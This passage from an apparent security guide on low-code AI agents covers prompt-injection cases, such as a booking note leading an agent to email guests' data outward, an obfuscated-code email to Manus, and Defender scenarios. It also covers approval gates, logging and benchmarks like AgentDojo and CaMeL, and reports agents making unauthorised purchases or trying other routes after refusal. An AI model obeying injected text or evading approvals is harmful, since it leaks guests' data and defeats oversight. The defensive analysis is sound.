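- Other request: yes or no

An If node checks that every answer is one of the permitted options, and the workflow saves the answers with the booking. The staff agent's lookup returns these answers, along with the dates and the room, but never the note. If the form mentions an allergy, a member of staff reads the original note in the hotel's booking system.

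The form has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible results. An attacker's note can only select one of them, however cleverly it is written. The builder can check in advance what the workflow would do with each result, which would be impossible for every possible paragraph of text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that several model providers can enforce such a format as the model writes. If the provider doesn't, the workflow can check the answer, ask again if it is invalid, and pass the note to a person if the second answer is also invalid.

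The attacker can still produce false answers that fit the form. A note might make the first model report a late arrival and a request for a cot when the guest wants neither. Front desk staff would then wait until midnight and set up an unnecessary cot, which is annoying, but the attacker could have caused the same trouble by ticking two boxes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept several risks on similar grounds. A harmful file may cause the agent to classify it as an invoice, but the attacker could have submitted a fake invoice instead. A CV with injected instructions may get a high score, but so could an ordinary CV that exaggerates.

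This reasoning fails if an answer on the form gives the email's writer a power they didn't already have. Suppose the hotel adds the field "Refund due: yes or no", lets the first model fill it in from guests' emails, and gives the second agent a tool that pays whenever the answer is yes. An attacker then only needs to get the first model to answer yes, which passes every format check. The workflow should use the payment record and the cancellation terms to determine whether a refund is due. The form can still record that a guest has asked for a refund, because guests are entitled to decide whether to ask.

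OpenAI cautions that structured outputs don't fully remove the risk. False answers are one reason, and careless changes are another. For example, a "summary" field added so that staff needn't open the note would carry the attacker's sentences straight to the second agent. If the first model also filled in the booking number, a note in booking 4480 could cause the answers to be attached to booking 4481. The workflow should take that number from the record that contains the note.

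The split also doesn't protect against text that the receptionist brings in herself. If she pastes a guest's email into the chat and asks the assistant to deal with it, the email goes straight to the agent that has tools. That agent can't send records to the attacker or alter a price directly, but it could move another guest's dates. The builder could route these emails through a form too, or require approval before the staff agent changes a booking.

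### What is left for an agent to do

A sceptic could reasonably object that the guests' assistant no longer needs a language model. It only shows one booking, changes the dates and number of guests, and sends a standard email. A web page with a calendar and a "Save" button could do the same.

For many hotels, that page would be the better choice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests considering alternatives to an agent for repetitive tasks, including getting rid of the task, because they may carry less risk.

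The model is still useful for interpreting what people write. A guest can type "we'll be a day late and my mother is coming too", and the model can turn this into a new arrival date and one more guest. It can also do this in another language, clarify an unclear date, and answer a question about breakfast in the same conversation. It can do all of this without being free to choose recipients, prices or booking numbers.

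The limits reduce an agent's usefulness more when its next step depends on what the model has just read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant would lose little from a fixed plan, because other people's messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it can't read the results of its first query, it can't detect that they are incomplete and try another. A coding assistant that receives only formal descriptions of outside software loses the examples and explanations that programmers rely on.

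The same division runs through the hotel's work:

| Task | Can the builder list the steps in advance? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Change dates and send a confirmation | Yes | Limited agent or web form |
| List tomorrow's cots and late arrivals | Yes | One model call per note, then ordinary nodes |
| Answer questions about parking | Yes | Agent with access to the information sheet only |
| Find out why two families have the same room | No, each email or payment may point to another record | Agent with a choice of read-only tools; staff correct the bookings |
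| Rearrange 14 rooms from a wedding organiser's emails | No, the requests conflict and change | Agent drafts a plan; staff carry it out |

In the last two tasks, the agent needs freedom to investigate but not to make the final change. OpenAI calls the relevant limit the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For the double booking, that would be giving a receptionist a wrong answer, provided the agent can't send data out. The answer could still do harm if she acts on it without checking.

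Some tasks do need an agent that both chooses and acts. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It may renew the subscription to continue its work, even though nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals, and an employee would probably ask a manager. The agent is useful because it can handle invoices that the rules didn't anticipate, but the same flexibility can also lead it to make an unauthorised purchase. OpenAI recommends letting routine invoices proceed and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

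Strict limits can also fail because people work around them. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards less supervised tools. At the hotel, a receptionist who can't send a copy to a guest's sister might ask a colleague to restore the old email tool "just for staff". That tool has a recipient field, so an email pasted into the staff chat could again get other guests' bookings sent to an outside address.

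## The case for human approval before sensitive actions

The receptionist who can't send a copy of a confirmation to a guest's sister has a fair complaint. The hotel could restore her old email tool if it required human approval. The agent could again choose any recipient, but n8n would hold each email until a person had seen the address and approved the email.

People who favour human approval don't trust a filter or a model with actions that can't be undone. OpenAI gives the broadest advice, telling builders who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol to have users confirm "every operation, including reads and writes". n8n's *Production AI Playbook* recommends confirmation before critical actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and database writes. n8n adds that its gate enforces approval, unlike a system message instruction telling the model to seek it.

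### How n8n's approval gate works

An approval gate pauses a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. In n8n, the builder adds a human review step between the agent node and the tool, then chooses where approval requests go, such as Slack, Gmail, WhatsApp or n8n's own chat. The builder can gate every tool or only some.

Suppose the hotel gates "send email", and the receptionist asks the assistant to send the sister a copy.

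1. The model requests "send email" with the sister's address, a subject and a text.
2. The workflow pauses before the tool runs, and n8n sends a request to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer sees the tool's name and the inputs that the model chose. The builder writes the message and inserts these details with two variables, `$tool.name` and `$tool.parameters`.
4. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs with those inputs. If the reviewer refuses, n8n cancels the call and informs the model.
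5. The model runs again and tells the receptionist what happened.

n8n advises builders to explain in the system message which tools need approval and how the agent should respond to a refusal, perhaps by suggesting alternatives. That last suggestion needs care. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent simply tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the hotel gated "send email" but later added an ungated text message tool, a refused agent could send the same data by text.

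Approving the agent's final output is a different control. It works in n8n's example because a person approves the model's draft reply to a customer before a later node on the main path sends it. It wouldn't help against the note in booking 4480, because the agent sends that email before it produces its final output. Approving every reply would stop the false night manager, but having a receptionist read every reply would save her little or no work compared with answering the chat herself.

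Creatio, another low-code platform, handles approval as a policy. According to Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*, a policy can cover one agent or every agent in the workspace. This is an advantage over n8n's gate, which a builder must add to each new agent. However, a new Creatio policy starts in "Observe" mode, which logs calls without blocking them, so there is no gate until a builder switches the policy to "Enforce".

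### Who approves

An approval step is useless if the request goes to the wrong person. Suppose the hotel requires approval for "look up booking" and sends the requests through n8n's chat. When the man posing as the night manager asks for booking 4472, the Approve button appears in his own chat window, and he clicks it.

n8n's settings make this mistake possible on the public chat page that n8n hosts. n8n's *Chat* explains that the node which displays the buttons doesn't work with a chat window embedded in another website, so a hotel with an embedded window would have to send its requests elsewhere anyway.

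The same arrangement helps when the person in the chat is the victim. The receptionist asks when the guest in booking 4480 arrives, and is then asked to approve emailing bookings 4481 and 4482 to an unfamiliar address. She knows she didn't ask for an email, so she has good reason to refuse. A colleague who received the approval request in Slack wouldn't know what she had asked and might assume she wanted the email sent.

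The guest on Tuesday, whose conversation contains the attacker's house rule about copying confirmations, could also refuse when she saw a second address. But the workflow can't distinguish her from the attacker who wrote the rule. It is therefore sensible to ask for approval from the person the action could harm, or from someone who works for them. Guests can confirm changes to their own verified bookings, and requests that affect anyone else go to the front desk.

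Creatio offers both arrangements. In "self-confirmation" the chat user approves, and in "delegated approval" the request goes to a designated role. Microsoft's planned version for Copilot Studio resembles the first. *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a Microsoft roadmap entry from September, listed it as in development. Requests will appear in the channel where people use the agent, and users will be able to approve, approve for the session or deny. If a session approval covers every later call to the same tool, a receptionist who approves one harmless confirmation would also approve the email requested in the note in booking 4480.

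Someone other than the intended reviewer may answer an approval request. By default, n8n's Slack messages contain response links, and n8n's *Approvals* warns that anyone who has a link can respond and that n8n can't identify who clicked. This makes it hard to follow n8n's own advice to log the reviewer's identity with every decision. A preview version lets the builder list the permitted approvers and records who responded, but if the list is empty, anyone who can see the message can approve.

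For a time, n8n counted a bot's visit to an approval link as a response. *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit* (michael-radency, 2025) fixed this. The bots were probably programs that chat services use to preview links.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the false night manager asks the hotel's original assistant to change the email address on booking 4472 so that the next confirmation goes to him. This time, the request goes to the front desk for approval. The table compares an approval message built from n8n's two variables with one that gives a receptionist enough information to judge the request.

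| What she needs to know | Tool name and inputs only | With details added |
|---|---|---|
| Whose record it is | Booking 4472 | Booking 4472, Ms Okafor, arriving Saturday |
| What will change | The new address | The old address and the new one |
| Who asked | Missing | A visitor to the public chat, not signed in |
| What the model had read | Missing | The visitor's claim to be the night manager |

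Ordinary nodes should supply the added details, because the attacker's text could influence a summary written by the agent. For example, the agent can return only the proposed change. A database node then fetches the current record, an approval node sends the old and new values to the front desk, and an If node lets the update run only after approval. Creatio has ready-made variables for short and full details of a change.

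The message should also mark the untrusted text as a quotation and name its source. Otherwise a note such as "the manager has already agreed to this" could mislead the receptionist as well as the model.

Some harmful requests look innocent even when every input is visible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the earlier steps reveal that the file contains what the user wanted to withhold.

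Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer reviewed 12 actions by an agent that handled email, documents or purchases. Six of the actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
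| Description and exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, user's instructions and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

n8n's example message is closest to the second row. Adding the instructions and the history helped, although reviewers took longer and refused slightly more legitimate actions. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the difference in harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The new layout made no difference for actions whose harm depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

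Even with the best layout, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful actions. They were volunteers, not professional reviewers, and the study was small and exploratory.

### When nobody answers

An approval request may arrive when no one is available to review it, such as when a guest writes at eleven at night and the front desk is empty until seven. n8n's approval nodes on the main path have an optional time limit, after which the workflow continues without any approval data. A condition that only checks whether the reviewer refused would then let the action run, so the builder should check for explicit approval instead. n8n recommends separate branches for approved, refused and timed-out requests, with timed-out requests going to a backup reviewer or a manager. It suggests a limit of two to four hours for everyday decisions.

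n8n's instructions for gated tools describe approval and refusal but not what happens when nobody answers. The hotel should therefore leave a test request unanswered before it opens the chat to guests. Users have reported trouble here. In *Chat node (send and wait for response) leaves execution stuck*, a user of version 2.9.4 described runs that stayed in a waiting state after someone closed the browser tab. Another thread, *HITL on latest 2.10.4*, concerns a tool that ran after approval by email but whose result never reached the agent. The agent then has no confirmation that the email went out and might try to send it again.

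Creatio's rules are clearer. If the chat user doesn't respond within five minutes, the request goes to a designated approver, and after another 60 minutes without an answer, the agent receives a refusal. Builders can change both time limits.

Refusal is the safe default for a sensitive action. Agno, a framework for programmers, also offers automatic approval after a time limit, recommended for cases where the risk is low and delays are harmful. This would be unsafe for the hotel's email tool, because an attacker could send a message while everyone was asleep and the action would be approved without review.

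### How well people judge requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The largest test of approval fatigue involves Claude Code, a coding agent that asks programmers for approval before it runs commands on their computers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

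The result is striking but suits Anthropic, which used it to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. People may also be less careful in a test environment than with their own files.

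*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about coding agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the request didn't give the user enough information. For instance, a short command can look routine but run a script full of code that the user hasn't seen.

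An email to a strange address is easier to judge than a line of code, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a hotel. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people outside the software industry doing more familiar tasks. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though no attacker was involved.

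The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Their decisions depended heavily on how the action looked. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group of 35 first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to decide on every action. The people who received fewer requests were therefore not more careful. The study provides little evidence about fatigue, because the average participant finished in about 11 minutes. It also compared whole designs, so the cause of the difference is unclear. All the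 groups felt similarly in control, including the one that blocked least.

The three studies also differ in how often reviewers saw a harmful or unwanted request. These appeared half the time in Hossain and colleagues' study, seven times in 18 in Yan's, and once per session in Anthropic's. Anthropic's reviewers did much worse than the others. Rarity is only one of many possible explanations, but the hotel's reviewers would see attacks even less often.

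### Approval for a few actions only

n8n recommends gating only high-risk tools. Lookups and web searches can run freely, while contracts, payments and deletions wait for a person. A count for the hotel shows how much this changes.

Suppose the season's 10,000 messages arrive over 125 days, or 80 a day. On a typical day the agent makes 40 lookups and 12 updates and sends 12 emails. The last column is based on 33 seconds per decision, the time a decision took with the best layout in the test by Hossain and colleagues.

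| What needs approval | Requests a day | Reviewer's time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 64 | 35 minutes |
| Updates and emails | 24 | 13 minutes |
| Only what the fixed limits don't allow | 2 | 1 minute |

The thirty-five minutes would be spread over a 16-hour day, with a request reaching the front desk every 15 minutes, usually while someone was checking in a guest. In the last row, the workflow makes date changes at the calculated price and sends standard confirmations to the address on the booking by itself. A person sees only the exceptions, such as the copy for the sister or a refund outside the normal terms.

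Some of Anthropic's usage data support this approach. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes for whole tasks. Users may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but they evidently read them. For the wedding organiser's 14 rooms, the receptionist could likewise approve one list of old and new rooms instead of 14 separate updates, as long as the workflow then makes only the changes on the list.

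Selective approval depends on choosing the right tools to restrict. Tenable's researchers, for example, obtained three customers' card details through lookups that needed no approval. The main example in Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop* requires approval for a search of the user's own mailbox, so at least one supplier treats reading data as sensitive. At the hotel, tying the lookup to a verified guest is a better control than 40 approval requests a day.

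n8n also suggests that a step whose reviewer approves 99% of outputs could run without approval, apart from occasional spot checks. This makes sense for measuring the quality of drafts but not for attacks. If the hotel gated every call, staff would decide on about 8,000 requests in a season. Suppose ten of them came from attackers. A receptionist who caught all ten would approve 99.9%, and one who never read a request would approve 100%. By n8n's rule, the hotel would remove the gate in both cases.

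To tell the two receptionists apart, the hotel could use Anthropic's method and occasionally send a fake request, such as one to email someone's booking to an unknown address, with the tool disconnected.

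## The case for logging, alerting and blocking at run time

The controls described so far depend on someone predicting what an attacker will try. Tenable, for example, didn't expect its travel agent to return three reservations by repeating a single-record lookup.

People who favour run-time controls expect more surprises like this, so they want to record what agents do, raise an alarm when an agent does something unusual, and block the worst actions before they complete. Microsoft argues that the people who build low-code agents often lack the expertise to anticipate attacks, while security teams can't see what the agents are doing. Microsoft's security researchers add that a manipulated agent may stay within its permissions, which makes the attack hard for traditional controls to detect. Tenable advises companies to track agents' actions for signs of leaks or departures from business rules.

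### What to record for each tool call

Suppose the hotel's staff use the original tools behind a login, a Guardrails node screens their messages, and the attack through the note in booking 4480 succeeds. A useful record of the resulting email would contain the following.

| Item | Entry for this email |
|---|---|
| Session | ID of the receptionist's chat |
| User | The receptionist's account |
| Triggering text | Her question about the arrival time |
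| Data read just before | Bookings 4480, 4481 and 4482, including the note |
| Tool | "Send email" |
| Inputs | Outside address, subject, text with two guests' details |
| Result | Sent at 14:07 |
| Filter score | 0.0 for her question; tool results not screened |
| Approval | None required |

If the log includes the receptionist's question and the data that the agent read, an investigator can see that she never asked for an email and can find the note that contained the instruction to send one. Otherwise, she would appear to have sent the email herself, since it came from her session.

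The workflow should save the log entry before the tool runs and add the result afterwards. If the run crashes in between, the incomplete entry shows staff that the email may have gone out. For a change to a booking, the entry should also include the old value so that staff can restore it.

Microsoft's instructions for companies that build security products for Copilot Studio are a good model. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio can send the security product the user's message, the recent chat, the outputs of earlier tools, the chosen tool and its inputs, and the IDs of the agent, user and conversation. It can also send a "thought", the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool. The thought may help an investigator, but the attacker's text could have influenced it.

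### What n8n records

By default, n8n saves the data of every run, whether it succeeds or fails. Staff can open a past run and see the data each node processed. However, a visitor who opens five bookings with five messages leaves five separate runs, all marked as successful.

The execution history may also be short. HostAdvice's *Data Retention Policies for n8n Execution Logs (Guide)* lists limits of 7 days and 2,500 runs for n8n's Starter cloud plan, and 30 days and 25,000 runs for Pro. At 80 messages a day, the hotel would reach the time limit first on either plan. If these figures are right, a hotel on the Starter plan would have no record left of an exchange if a guest complained about it two weeks later.

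n8n can send alerts through an error workflow. n8n's *Handle errors gracefully* explains that this separate workflow runs when another one fails and can notify staff by email or Slack. It wouldn't react to the note in booking 4480, because that run succeeds. A builder can add a Stop And Error node, which n8n offers for forcing a run to fail under chosen conditions. n8n warns that error workflows don't start when someone runs the main workflow by hand, so the hotel has to test its alarm with a real chat message. Inside a tool's own small workflow, it is simpler to have an If node send the alert and return a refusal to the agent.

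Enterprise customers can also stream log events to an outside system. n8n's *Stream logs to external systems* lists events for tool calls, memory reads and writes, and model responses. An outside copy is valuable if an attacker takes over the n8n server and deletes the local history.

Log streaming has some gaps that a security team should know about:

- n8n lists the fields of its workflow events but not those of its AI events. A customer should check that tool calls arrive with their inputs before building alerts on them.
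- The user ID in a workflow event identifies the owner of the run, not the guest in the chat.
- After five failed deliveries within a minute, n8n by default temporarily stops sending events to that destination. The security team could mistake the silence for a quiet day.

A hotel without the Enterprise plan can build its own log. Each tool becomes a small workflow that writes one row to a database table before it acts and another afterwards. The builder sets the session ID with a formula so that the model can't choose it. n8n's *Understand executions* says that only the main run counts towards the plan's quota, so these extra workflows don't use it up.

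### What Copilot Studio records

Microsoft's security product, Defender, collects audit logs from Copilot Studio agents and lets security staff search data about the agents. According to *Control 1.8*, a guide published on GitHub, records of agents' activity reach Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, in near real time through a Microsoft 365 connector.

Without the connector, Defender continues to block suspicious tool calls, but no alerts appear in the Defender portal, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. A company that overlooks the connector could therefore block repeated attacks without its security team knowing about them.

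### Personal data and injected text in the logs

A full log of the hotel's assistant contains a copy of every booking it has opened, including allergies. An employee who can't open the booking system may still be able to read those copies in n8n.

n8n's *Redact execution data* describes an Enterprise feature that hides this data from people who view past runs. It is off by default. Authorised staff can reveal the data for a particular run, and n8n records who did so. The stored data itself doesn't change, so anyone with direct access to n8n's database can still read it.

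Redaction also removes the data from log streaming, so an outside alerting system would receive a run's status and timing but no email address to check. The hotel's own logging nodes would still receive everything, because redaction doesn't affect data passing between nodes. They could store booking numbers, recipients and changed values for a year, and the full text for a much shorter time, with only one or two people able to read it.

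Logs can also expose secrets. OSV's *GHSA-89gh-3pgc-v5h2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how n8n wrote secret values from some language-model credentials into the run data in plain text, although its interface masked them. n8n had fixed the flaw by July 2026, but the values can remain in old runs, so the entry advises administrators to replace any keys that n8n may have stored this way.

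The log also contains the attacker's text. If a manager asks an agent to summarise the week's activity from the log, the agent will read the note from booking 4480 and may follow the instructions in it. A model that reads logs should therefore have no tools.

### Three alerts for the hotel

The hotel can't list every possible attack, but it knows some things its assistant should never do. Alerts for those actions suit the original assistant, which can choose any booking number, price and recipient.

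| Alert | Harm already done when it fires | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A public chat session asks for a third guest's booking | Up to two guests' details disclosed | Refuse the lookup, withhold the reply and end the session |
| A saved price differs from the rate table | One wrong price, which staff can correct | Restore the price and disable "update booking" |
| An email goes to an address not on file | The data has left the hotel | Revoke the mailbox credential and warn the guests affected |

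A guest normally needs to open one booking and might open a second by mistyping a number, so it is reasonable to block the third. The lookup workflow has to count the bookings logged under the session ID, because no single run contains them all. If it counts them before searching the database, the attacker posing as the night manager gets at most two guests' details.

He gets nothing if he asks for all three in one message and the workflow withholds the reply. An If node after the agent can withhold it if streaming is off, because the node can now check the log as well as the agent's final text.

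The attacker could instead start a new chat after every two bookings. To catch this, the hotel also needs to count lookups across all public chats. The assistant makes about 40 lookups on a typical day, so 20 in an hour would be worth investigating.

An alert on every price change would go off whenever a guest moved to a night with a different rate. Alerting only when the new price doesn't match the rate table avoids these false alarms. When the alert fires, the record is already wrong, but the hotel probably hasn't lost any money yet.

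An alert comes too late to stop an email, so the hotel should apply the same rule as a block before the email node. The workflow would refuse any address that is neither on the booking nor approved by staff. It should check recipients against the address the guest gave when reserving, because an attacker may have persuaded the assistant to change the one now on the booking. The alert in the table belongs in the mail server, where it also covers any workflow that lacks the block. The assistant needs its own mailbox for this, or every ordinary email from the front desk would trigger the alert.

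If the hotel has already fixed the booking number, price and recipient, the guests' agent shouldn't be able to trigger any of these alerts. An alert then means a limit has failed or someone has removed it, perhaps by restoring the old email tool for staff use. When attacks are rare, there should be far fewer false alarms than with a text classifier.

### Ending the session, disabling the tool, revoking the credential

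Ending a session affects only one visitor. The workflow adds the session ID to a blocklist, and a node after the chat trigger routes later messages in that session to a fixed reply. But a run that has already started may make several more tool calls unless someone cancels it, and the attacker can open a new chat within seconds.

Disabling the tool stops the same attack from any chat. The builder can set this up in advance by having each tool's workflow check an on/off value in a table before acting. A receptionist can then switch off "send email" without editing the workflow in a hurry.

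Revoking the credential works even if the fault is in n8n itself or the attacker has copied the key, but it is the most disruptive response because it stops everything else that uses the same account. If the assistant shares a database login with the front desk's booking screen, the receptionists lose access too. The hotel should therefore give the assistant its own accounts from the start.

Since the front desk is empty overnight, the workflow should end sessions and disable tools automatically. A false alarm might then leave guests without confirmations until morning, but that risk is tolerable for the sake of stopping a leak.

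In the morning, staff use the log to trace the email back to the note in booking 4480. They save copies of the relevant runs before n8n deletes them, remove the note, and search other bookings and the stored conversations for similar text. If they switched the tool back on without removing the note, the next question about booking 4480 could start the attack again.

### A warning after the code had run

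Manus is an AI agent that can read its user's email and run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported in October 2026 that researchers at Salt Labs had tested Manus's connection to Gmail.

Salt Labs first sent an email with hidden instructions. Manus identified the instructions as malicious and told the user. Salt Labs says the agent had been trying to follow them until a security mechanism interrupted it.

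The researchers then disguised a simple piece of code by writing it in an unusual form of JavaScript. The agent ran the code while decoding the email's content. Manus warned the user about this email too, but only after the code had run.

The code was only a basic test, and Salt Labs says the flaw can no longer be exploited. Manus isn't a low-code platform, but a low-code agent could fail the same way. Both emails produced a warning, but only the first warning came in time. Salt Labs concludes that checks on prompts and model behaviour are "necessary but not sufficient", and that security has to cover what the agent does with its tools.

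A late warning is often good enough when staff can reverse the action, as with a wrong price. A false alert also does less harm than a mistaken block. A receptionist spends a minute checking the alert and the guest notices nothing, while a mistaken block leaves the guest without a confirmation. The hotel should therefore reserve blocks for emails, refunds and other actions that it can't reverse.

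### Defender's check before each tool call

Microsoft sells a block of this kind for Copilot Studio, as part of Defender. An administrator switches it on for a whole environment, which may contain many agents, so it also protects agents whose builders have never heard of it. The check works as follows:

1. The orchestrator plans to use a tool, a topic or a knowledge source.
2. Before that step runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the user's message, recent chat history, earlier tool outputs, the planned action and its inputs, and details of the user and agent.
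3. Defender answers "allow" or "block". Microsoft gives a known prompt injection pattern as an example of something that leads to a block.
4. If the answer is "block", the agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message. Defender also creates an alert.

The company can have another supplier's product make the decision or build its own check, which can be simple. In Microsoft's example for developers, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the agent enters the right address but also adds an attacker's address in the BCC field. The check blocks the email because of the second address. A fixed rule could do this without a language model.

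The check has one second to answer, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if it doesn't. The developer instructions say that the tool runs as if the check had answered "allow". But Microsoft's setup page describes a setting for errors and late answers, which allows the action by default and can be changed to "Block the query". A note on the same page mentions only that the action is allowed. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a competing product, says that the setting applies. The setting may be newer than the other descriptions, since Directions on Microsoft (2025) also reported only that a missing answer is treated as approval.

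By default, every agent keeps working without protection if the security service fails. For an agent that can send customer records, "Block the query" is the better choice, even though the agent would then stop when the service fails.

One second is also short for a check that uses a language model. OpenAI's jailbreak check with GPT-4.1 mini takes a median of about 1.5 seconds, so it would miss the deadline more than half the time, and under the default setting those tool calls would go ahead.

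CrowdStrike describes two other limits. The check can only allow or block a whole tool call, so it can't remove the hidden copy and let the customer's email go through. It also runs only before the tool, so it can't stop a harmful result from reaching the model. Microsoft adds that Copilot Studio skips the check for classic agents, which don't use generative orchestration.

Companies must also accept sharing data with an outside supplier. Microsoft says they can't choose which data Copilot Studio sends, and that the supplier may store or process it in another region.

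### Microsoft's three scenarios

In January 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers described three attack scenarios that the check would stop. They based these on "observed and emerging" techniques, but they don't report how many real attacks Defender has blocked or how often it blocks harmless actions.

In one scenario, a finance agent processes every email sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's knowledge base for sensitive information and email the results back. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never retrieves the information. Administrators can see the blocked step in the agent's activity history.

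In the scenario with the malicious insider's SharePoint document, Defender intervenes later. The agent has already read the confidential file when Defender blocks its attempt to email the contents to the attacker. This prevents the leak, but the file's contents are now in the model's input. An administrator who saw only the blocked email might not realise that the agent had opened a file it had no reason to read.

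In the last scenario, a public support chatbot requires no login and has customer information in its knowledge base. An attacker asks it a series of questions to find out what it can do, much as the researchers at Tenable and Zenity Labs did before they took any data. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls.

If Defender missed the probing and allowed a search, the chatbot could disclose the customer information in its reply, and Defender would have no further tool call to block. Microsoft has since extended Defender's checks through Agent 365, its system for managing agents. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that Defender can now inspect the prompts and responses of Copilot Studio agents. rodtrent's *Runtime Protection for Agents* reports that Defender can also check what a tool returns if the company has registered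 that tool with Agent 365.

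## Whether filters or structural limits hold up in tests

Supporters of filters and supporters of structural limits disagree about how often an attack gets past a filter when the attacker can keep trying, and about how much useful work an agent loses when software fixes its recipients, data or sequence of steps. Researchers have measured both, but almost always on agents written by programmers.

### How a prompt injection test works

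Many of these tests follow *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four settings as a bank, a travel booking system, a team chat, and an office with email, calendar and files. Each attack case pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.

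The test software puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. It then runs the agent and inspects the result. If the attacker wanted a bank transfer, for example, the software checks whether the money moved, so nobody has to judge the agent's reply.

A hotel version would use the receptionist's question about booking 4480 as the user task and the attacker's note as the planted text. The software would check whether she got the right arrival time and whether an email went to the outside address.

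*Heads of Security* (2026) defines the three usual measures:

- **Clean utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share that it completes while the attacker's text is present.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

An attack success rate means little without a measure of utility. An agent that refused to answer whenever a booking had a note would never send the attacker's email, but it would be useless to the receptionist. Measuring utility alone is also inadequate, because an agent could score well by answering her question while also sending the email.

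The attack success rate counts only completed attacks. If the agent opened two strangers' bookings but never sent the email, the attack would count as a failure. These tests also assume an honest user, so their results apply to the note in booking 4480 but not to the fake night manager, who types his request himself.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, leaving little room to improve. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, is harder. According to *RAISED* (2026), text from outsiders in AgentDyn may also contain legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow, much like a hotel guest's request to send the confirmation to her sister.

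### How CaMeL fixes the plan

Several recent papers test CaMeL, the code-then-execute system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose the receptionist asks a CaMeL-style assistant to email the guest in booking 4480 a confirmation that includes the arrival time from the notes.

1. A planning model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools, but no booking data. It writes a short program: look up booking 4480, find the arrival time in the note, and email it to the guest's address.
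2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the booking with a label that records where each value came from.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the note and returns the arrival time.
4. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks the call against a rule. The rule might require the recipient to come from the guest's contact details, in which case the interpreter would refuse an address taken from the notes field.

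*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the first part of this protection control-flow integrity. Outside data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. The attacker's note therefore can't cause a lookup of booking 4481. It could still supply a false value for an existing step, and the rules are meant to handle that.

An agent with CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). That is a net loss of about seven tasks out of 97, and chance could account for part of the gap in a sample this small.

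Progent is a less restrictive structural defence. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary software blocks any others. The agent can still read outside data and choose its next step, as long as the list allows it.

### Filters and limits compared

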